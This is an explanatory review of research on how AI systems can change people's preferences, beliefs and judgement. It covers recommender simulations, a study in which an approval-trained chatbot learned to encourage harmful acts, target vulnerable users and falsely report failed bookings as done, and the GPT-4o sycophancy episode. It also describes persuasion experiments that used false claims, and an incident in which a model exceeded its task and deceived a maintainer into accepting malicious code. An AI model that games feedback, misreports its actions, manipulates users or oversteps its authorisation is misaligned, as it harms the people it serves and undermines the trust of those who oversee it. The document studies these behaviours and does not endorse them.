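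The simulated recommender offered each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side made partisan users more partisan, a rule loosely based on research into social media.

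The recommender learned to spend about the first quarter of the sequence finding out a user's political views. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. Then it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, whose opinions it couldn't change, the kind of articles he already liked.

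The recommender gained little from this, since a crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Yet the polarising strategy emerged every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system. The simulation isn't evidence that real users would respond this way, because the response was built in, but it does show that an ordinary learning algorithm can find such a weakness without any hint that it exists.

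Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why some remedies designed for reward tampering, in which an AI corrupts its own reward function, don't work for recommenders. Several of these remedies assume that the hidden quantity the AI might corrupt doesn't affect what the AI observes next. But a recommender observes clicks, which depend on the user's hidden preferences, and it needs those clicks to learn.

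Another remedy would transfer in principle. The developer models the user's preferences, freezes the model, and rewards the recommender for the clicks it predicts rather than the user's actual clicks. Changing her preferences then earns the recommender no extra reward. But the frozen model goes out of date. If she becomes interested in politics on her own, the recommender will keep showing her very little political content.

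### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the frozen model in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs might be. A path-specific objective gives the AI credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate this credit, the developer estimates what the person's preferences would have been under some default behaviour and scores the AI as if the person had those preferences.

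If the music app's default is to leave the listener alone, each session of pop scores 0 because it is scored as if she still loved jazz. Leaving her alone then scores 20 against 0 for pop, and nobody has to work out how large a penalty should be.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which is worth 10 points, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, whereas a path-specific agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it has no incentive to cause. Similarly, the music app could follow the listener's taste if it changes for reasons other than the app's influence, so long as the developer keeps the estimate up to date.

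In the ice-cream case, an AI that behaves well gives up nine of the ten available points. A bigger drawback is that the method requires knowledge the developer may not have. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot determine how much of an action's effect came from changing someone's preferences. The developer also needs a simulator or strong assumptions about how preferences develop, and both are doubtful for real people.

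Even a perfect estimate would remove only the incentive to change users' interests, and recommendations could still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. It slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues also found that context swapping had disappointed because it kept the drift small only at first, while it slowed learning. It eventually made the recommendations more accurate, which led them to show users the same topics more often.

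Path-specific objectives have a serious limit. They remove a recommender's incentive to change a user, but it can still change her as a side effect. If the articles she finds most interesting also happen to radicalise her, the recommender will radicalise her by recommending them. Path-specific objectives are therefore safe only where unintended influence is mostly harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

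### A chatbot trained on approval

In 2024, Williams and colleagues extended the question from toy recommenders to language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations and was then updated using those the simulated users rated best and worst. The conversations lasted one or two turns and began from about 128,000 different openings in four settings.

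- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
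- In political chats, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever users believed, however extreme.

In the version where only 2% of therapy users rewarded encouragement, each conversation came with notes about the user. The notes implied that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The chatbot learned to use these notes to target vulnerable users, but it could also target them when the notes did not call them gullible. Training also made harmful behaviour much more common in larger models, up to Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters.

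Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm, with mixed results. They added ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to catch.

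This experiment is limited evidence that training can teach an AI to change its users' preferences. Williams and colleagues call the result feedback gaming, and avoid the word "tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as to preferences or values. The therapy users already wanted to drink or steal, and the chatbot learned to tell them what they wanted to hear. The advice setting comes closer to changing people, since undecided users made up their minds. But the simulation guaranteed that users who took the risk would enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

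The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to find and exploit people's weaknesses, but it doesn't show that training can teach a model to give people new desires. Because no humans took part, it also can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. Their result makes the general mechanism more credible, but it concerns false beliefs about an answer, not changed preferences.

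### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap until it could restore the earlier version.

OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its checks before release mostly looked good, but none tested specifically for flattery.

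The episode closely resembles the experiment by Williams and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and its account doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if users come to regret being flattered, just as a longer horizon helps against clickbait, but not if the flattery changes what they want. The music app's listener and Alice, with her fast food, are both very satisfied in the long term after their preferences changed. OpenAI later promised to test for flattery before release and to let such problems block a launch. These promises are more reassuring because they don't rely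 on users' satisfaction.

### Are chatbots' training conversations too short for this?

A sceptic could reply that most chatbots learn from short exchanges. If training scores each answer separately, it can't directly teach a chatbot to spend months changing someone's tastes, because it never rewards the months of work. Some evidence supports this. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, the process became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Chatbots also learn partly from paid raters but usually get no information about them, so they can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general.

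But an AI may still learn to change its users' preferences when exchanges are short. In the music app example, converting the listener to pop scored nothing within a single session because she gave the conversion session 0 points. Suppose instead that she rates that session at the end, when she already likes pop, and gives it 5. Converting her then scores 5 points in one session, while playing jazz scores 2. The same can happen with a chatbot if its answer affects the user before the user rates it. The therapy chats in the experiment were only one reply long, and the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful habits.

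A habit learned in short exchanges can also have slow effects that training never rewarded. A chatbot that learns to agree with people in single answers will presumably agree with the same person hundreds of times over a year. If all that agreement changes what the person wants, the change is a side effect, like the drift that remained under path-specific objectives.

Companies may also be running an outer selection process. OpenAI compares candidate versions of its models partly by how people rate and use them. If it repeatedly kept whichever version brought people back most often, it could select for slow influence on users that no single round of training would reward. Population-based training selected for cooperation in a similar way. This is a conjecture, and the selection would be weak because OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas the simulated populations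 went through selection every few steps.

Training may not stay limited to short exchanges, either. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, wants models to learn continuously from each user's ratings, corrections and engagement, instead of being trained to suit an average user who may not exist. She lists psychological manipulation and locking in a person's present values among the dangers, but thinks fixed safety limits can manage them. An assistant built this way could learn from months of one person's reactions, so the argument based on short exchanges wouldn't apply to it.

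## How far can AI systems change what people believe and do?

An AI that has learned to try to influence people may still be bad at it. Researchers distinguish an AI's propensity to manipulate (how often it tries) from its efficacy (how much people change as a result). In most experiments on human participants, researchers instruct the AI to persuade, so the results are evidence of its efficacy but not of whether it would try to persuade people without being told to.

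In the usual experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that argues for it, and then rate it again. Other participants, chosen at random, have no such conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points. Random assignment matters because people who seek out political arguments with a chatbot may differ from people who don't.

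### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

The largest study of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). They collected 76,977 responses from more than 42,000 UK adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. On average, the persuasive set-ups shifted people's views by 9.4 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

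Hackenburg and colleagues also compared ways of making an AI more persuasive.

| Change to the AI | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Sending the draft reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
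| An instruction to give many facts and much evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be about the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness probably comes from post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. Choosing among drafts made a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. A group without a large company's resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

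The small gain from information about the user is surprising, given how much people worry about political messages tailored to individuals. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, but Hackenburg and colleagues' result on that point is more reliable because their sample was far larger.

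Facts mattered more than psychological technique. Telling a model to appeal to the user's moral values worked worse than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Many of those claims were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, since conversations with more of them were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model makes more mistakes when it has to produce a lot of evidence quickly.

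By their estimate, combining the most persuasive choices would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they started out opposed. The AI would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly a third would be inaccurate. Such a conversation is hard to classify as either rational persuasion or manipulation, because the person receives reasons she could in theory inspect and reject, but hardly anyone can check 22 claims during a ten-minute chat.

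Hause Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern among voters during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that brief chats moved people towards the candidate they liked less, even before the 2024 contest between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told AIhub that the models persuade by making many factual claims, and that even accurate claims can mislead by omission. However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and the researchers measured stated preferences for candidates rather than votes.

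### Do AI systems persuade better than people?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the available early comparisons of language models and humans and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness. It covered only seven studies, and their results depended heavily on the model, the topic and whether the AI could hold a conversation.

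In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) made the comparison harder for the AI by paying human persuaders when they succeeded. The 1,242 participants included quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, and persuaders, who tried to steer them towards either a right or a wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders.

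Claude's lead over humans was larger when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 35.4% when a human did. People got 70.2% of the questions right when they took the quiz alone and 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer. DeepSeek v3, which Liu and colleagues tested later, was better than humans at misleading people but not significantly more persuasive overall.

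Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then recruited much stronger opponents. They analysed 18,978 text conversations in which the AI competed with members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

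The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead only slightly. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

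The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

So this isn't good evidence that AI systems understand people better than a champion debater does. A debater might also do better face to face, where nobody has to type. But a company that wants to persuade people by text has no reason to slow its AI down, so the AI's advantage is real in any written conversation.

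### Can an AI persuade people of things that aren't true?

True claims might be more persuasive than false ones because they have better evidence behind them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

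When Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, participants' belief in a theory rose by 13.6 points if the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points if the AI argued against it. The ordinary version with safeguards shifted belief about as much in both directions. Participants also thought the AI gave stronger arguments and more new information when it promoted the theory.

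Truth did have some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Participants who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation in which the AI corrected its false claims, and they ended up believing the theory less than they had before the first conversation. This is encouraging, but outside an experiment people may not receive a correction.

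Costello and colleagues then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief about as well, but when it promoted theories, belief rose by only 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than before. Part of this drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not make its assigned case. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell sharply.

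When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. It could still select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them, a practice called paltering. For example, a chatbot could make an unrelated rumour seem plausible by accurately listing past secret government experiments, and a fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would find no errors.

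Newer models differed greatly in how readily they misled people. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points when they were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 was told to promote the theory but usually argued against it or refused, and belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a model that resists such instructions, but that won't stop a propagandist who can use another one.

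### How long do the effects last?

Much of the immediate effect fades. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When they contacted participants from the contest with human experts again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

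If participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, we wouldn't expect any effect to last for months. But the lasting effect is small, and these studies don't establish whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase it. This matters because an AI that people use every day could repeat its argument many times.

### Why did eight weeks of hidden persuasion do so little?

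In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated persuasion under much more natural conditions. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the chatbot as they normally would for four weeks, and then the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

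One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and after eight weeks some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

The hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), and the open conversation shifted them by about half a point (0.36 standard deviations). One standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average, was about 1.4 points.

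Suppose 100 people stand in order of their support for basic income, and their opinions follow a bell curve. Someone in the middle would move past about 14 people if her support rose by 0.36 standard deviations, and past one if it rose by 0.034.

Velez and colleagues also treated support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as if it were a vote. The open conversation changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. (A real change of 1 point could still decide a close election.)

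One reason for the gap is that the hidden argument rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had heard basic income mentioned. The researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. To estimate the effect on people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the 51-percentage-point increase in the share of people who received it:

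0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

So rarity accounts for about a factor of two in the tenfold gap. The message was also weak, since a typical hidden-persuasion conversation had about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings but were no more persuaded, so several passing remarks apparently don't have the effect of one sustained argument.

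Timing explains some of the rest. Participants gave their opinions minutes after the open conversation, but possibly weeks after the last hidden argument. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14. This comparison is only suggestive, because those people weren't a random group.

The effect of the open conversation would presumably have faded too. If it faded as much as the AI's effect did in the contest with human experts, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.05 after several months. The tenfold gap is a fair comparison of the effects researchers measured on the day, but it probably exaggerates the difference in lasting influence.

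The chatbot could persuade people fairly well when they were already discussing the relevant subject with it. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. This shifted their views by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

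People who received the hidden persuasion also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully could expect a larger effect, but also more suspicion.

This study is the best evidence so far on covert political persuasion by an everyday chatbot, and it should make people less worried about a chatbot that slips opinions into unrelated conversations. But it doesn't set an upper limit on hidden influence, because the chatbot had restrained instructions and no special training in persuasion. On the other hand, the researchers paid people to keep using it and chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, so an ordinary company might achieve even less.

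### Hidden motives in a conversation about the decision itself

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) found much larger effects from covert influence. In the study, 233 participants considered hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They discussed the decision with a neutral AI, an AI with a hidden aim, or an AI with both a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

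In the emotional scenarios, 42.3% of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the AI that had only a hidden aim, compared with 12.8% after the neutral AI. In the financial scenarios, the manipulative AIs produced harmful shifts about 60% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the neutral AI in those scenarios, 28.3% and 35.8%, both well below 60%. The psychological tactics added little. Most participants considered the manipulative AIs helpful.

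Participants lost no money by choosing badly, and people might be more careful with their own savings. The sample was also small. Still, the contrast with Velez and colleagues' result makes sense. Their chatbot had to wait for a chance to mention basic income to someone who wanted help with something else, whereas Sabour and colleagues' participants consulted the AI about the decision it was trying to influence.

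### Is it harder to influence people outside the laboratory?

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Paid study participants have to read what a chatbot writes, but voters can close the window or never open it. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would not transform campaigning.

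Tadepalli goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it. This is a reason to doubt that the laboratory effects carry over fully. But it is weaker evidence than a field experiment, because successful covert persuasion might be hard to notice, and campaigns may still be learning to use the technology.

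In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) brought together two years of its own research, which included dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. The contest with expert persuaders was one of these studies, and some of them measured actions as well as opinions. For example, *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a study of 14,779 adults, a conversation of about ten minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%.

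The AI Security Institute also lists real attempts at influence, such as extremist groups using AI to expand their recruitment. It warns that these examples don't show how effective the influence is.

One of its own incidents is better evidence about propensity. In the summer of 2026, a model assigned a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its task without authorisation and used deceptive tactics to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. This is only one incident, and the aim was to solve the challenge rather than to change anyone's values. But it shows that an AI can try to influence people as a means to another goal, as the means argument predicts.

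Simon's point about attention applies less to this kind of case. A campaign has to reach thousands of people who would rather think about something else. A software maintainer has to read proposed code changes, and the AI needs only one person to agree.

### Could a far more capable system persuade almost anyone?

The evidence suggests that AI systems become more persuasive steadily, rather than suddenly, as they scale up. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, gaining another 10 points from computing power alone would take more than a millionfold increase. The trend may not hold over so large a range, and the gains could turn out larger or smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among the commercial models they tested, whose post-training varied.

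The two versions of GPT-4o suggest that better training could bring faster gains in persuasion. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23.2 points, about twice as much as the ordinary GPT-4o had. But the participants and instructions also differed, so the better model may not explain the whole difference.

A superintelligence might also use methods that these experiments don't test. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies. By that definition, beating a debater in a text chat demonstrates a fairly narrow skill. In a later article, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) places today's AI systems within the human range but argues that they could soon go well beyond it, and that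 superhuman persuasion would matter in many of the most likely early routes to AI takeover.

We can reasonably expect AI systems to become more persuasive than any human, since nothing suggests that human ability is the limit. But a system could reach that level and still be far from able to persuade almost anyone, since even the most gifted politicians leave many people unmoved. A persuader needs the other person to keep listening, whereas a stronger chess player can win without the opponent's help.

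The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued that people are much less gullible than most of us assume, because they have good reasons to be wary of what others tell them. Costello and colleagues cite this view as a reason to expect true claims to prevail over false ones. People respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which may partly explain why mass persuasion is so difficult.

The experimental evidence for this view is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people became warier with experience, and Claude's influence declined by about one percentage point with each question. After a quiz taker had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance with its later advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%.

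But people were poor at spotting false claims that they couldn't check. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with expert persuaders, whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Wariness seems to protect people best when they already know something about the subject or soon find out who was right. A superintelligence would have an advantage on subjects where people know nothing and can't soon find out who was right.

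People can also protect themselves without judging an AI system's arguments. They can refuse to talk to the system, require a second person's approval, or decide beforehand that no argument will make them hand over a password. These rules could fail if the system persuaded someone who could change them, but they would make its task harder, and cleverness alone might not overcome them. The claim that a superintelligence could talk almost anyone into almost anything is therefore speculation, and the experiments neither establish it nor rule it out.

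### Advice to people in power

An AI may not need superhuman persuasion to gain great influence. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company whose AI systems come to surpass humans at every task. They note that their story doesn't require superhuman persuasion, only excellent ordinary lobbying.

Suppose a minister asks an AI adviser whether AI systems should run more of the electricity grid. The adviser can influence her decision without changing her values, through the options it lists, the risks it estimates and the experts it recommends. If it understates the chance of a serious failure, even a minister who cares deeply about safety may approve the plan and believe the decision was her own.

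This kind of influence avoids the main obstacle that Velez and colleagues' chatbot faced. The minister raises the subject herself, wants a detailed answer and will probably act on it. The adviser also needs to influence very few people compared with an electorate. A change of opinion that faded within a month could still matter if she had already signed the contract.

Trust might strengthen the effect, but the evidence is uneven. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent AI users were harder to persuade. In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, the hidden persuasion had a larger effect on people who trusted the chatbot, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Sabour and colleagues' experiment, which used imaginary decisions, comes closest to the minister's situation, but none of these experiments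 tested a biased adviser on officials making real decisions.

Unlike quiz takers, people in power also have staff, political rivals and other advisers who may notice a bad recommendation, and they sometimes see the results of their decisions. These protections would work well against an adviser that was often wrong, but less well against a misaligned AI that gave excellent advice for years and misled people only when its own goals were at stake, because there would be very few bad recommendations to catch. If the staff and rivals all consulted the same AI, they might also repeat its bias instead of correcting it.

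Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could send it the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in its answers. This would work for a public chatbot that tried to influence millions of people. A private adviser to a minister is harder to audit, because the important questions may be secret and asked only once. Officials could keep records of the advice for later inspection and put the same question to systems from different developers before making an irreversible decision.

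## What does long use do to people's judgement and skills?

Long use of AI could make people worse at forming new opinions without changing the ones they already hold. They may stop checking claims, give up sooner on hard problems, or lose the skill to notice mistakes. These changes are harder to study than changes of opinion because researchers have to take the AI away to see what people can do without it, and few have followed anyone for more than a few weeks. Most of the evidence comes from records of real conversations, which can't establish cause and effect, or from experiments too short to show the effects of years of use.

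### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Transcripts rarely show what users truly value or what they did afterwards, so the researchers looked mainly for disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user expressing regret about sending a message the AI wrote.

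| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs that it really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted perception of reality | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Inauthentic value judgement | A user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
| Action against one's own values | A user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.018% |

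Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. To show the scale, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day:

at one in a thousand: 100,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100,000 a day

at the measured rate: 100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 a day

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so nobody knows whether the 76,000 severe conversations would involve 76,000 people or a much smaller number who have them repeatedly. The conversations probably aren't spread evenly across users. If they were, a user who had three conversations a day would have a severe one about every 14 months.

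The rate is also less certain than it looks. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but by that standard a moderate case that the model calls severe still counts as a success. Small errors matter a lot when a category is so rare. If the model wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. (The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the true rate higher.)

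Personal topics were much riskier than technical ones. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In some relationship conversations, the AI declared the user's partner abusive or narcissistic and wrote messages that the user apparently sent word for word. Users usually asked for these judgements and messages, and seldom objected to them.

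The potential to disempower someone isn't the same as harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor also has this potential, because she controls both the treatment and the patient's understanding of it. There is some evidence of actual harm, though less than there is of potential harm. Users who had adopted conspiracy theories ended relationships or confronted the supposed plotters, and most of them went on believing. Users who had sent messages the AI wrote often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think they missed many cases, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it so. That is plausible, but some of the deluded users may have been deluded before they started using the chatbot, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much the AI contributed.

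Sharma and colleagues measured the rise in such conversations over the year to late 2025, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rate rose sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models can't fully explain the rise, because it built up over several months. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

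Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. Ratings were also higher than average when users had apparently come to believe something false, but much lower when they had acted against their own values. People can tell when a message has gone badly, but not that a belief is false while they still hold it, so their ratings can't be used to detect the most common kind of disempowerment.

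### Does an agreeable AI weaken people's judgement?

In those conversations, Claude distorted reality mainly by agreeing with users, and rarely by making things up. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy, and training on users' approval encourages it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The models also endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of the test cases taken from an online forum where readers had ruled that the writer was in the wrong.

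Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that took their side less readily. On a seven-point scale, the people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments and 2,405 participants.

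These experiments were randomised, so the difference between the chatbots' effects is real. But they don't show that talking to a sycophantic AI is worse than talking to nobody, because the other chatbot may have made people humbler than they would have been alone.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others consulted an AI, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. The AI brought participants with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. If flattery entrenches people, they should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the AI to move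 participants further apart.

An even more flattering version of the AI weakened this effect but still didn't move people's views further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned from the facts and counterarguments in the AI's replies and discounted the flattery. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did, which is some evidence against the idea that regular use makes people more susceptible to flattery.

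The two sets of results may differ because they involved different kinds of decisions. An AI has useful information about investing, but its only information about a user's quarrel comes from the user. If so, sycophancy does the most damage where the user is the only source of information, which fits the high rates that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations about relationships.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to different chatbots or to none. Those given a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with a sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70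 for people with a neutral chatbot. They didn't spend less time with others, and their intellectual humility didn't change.

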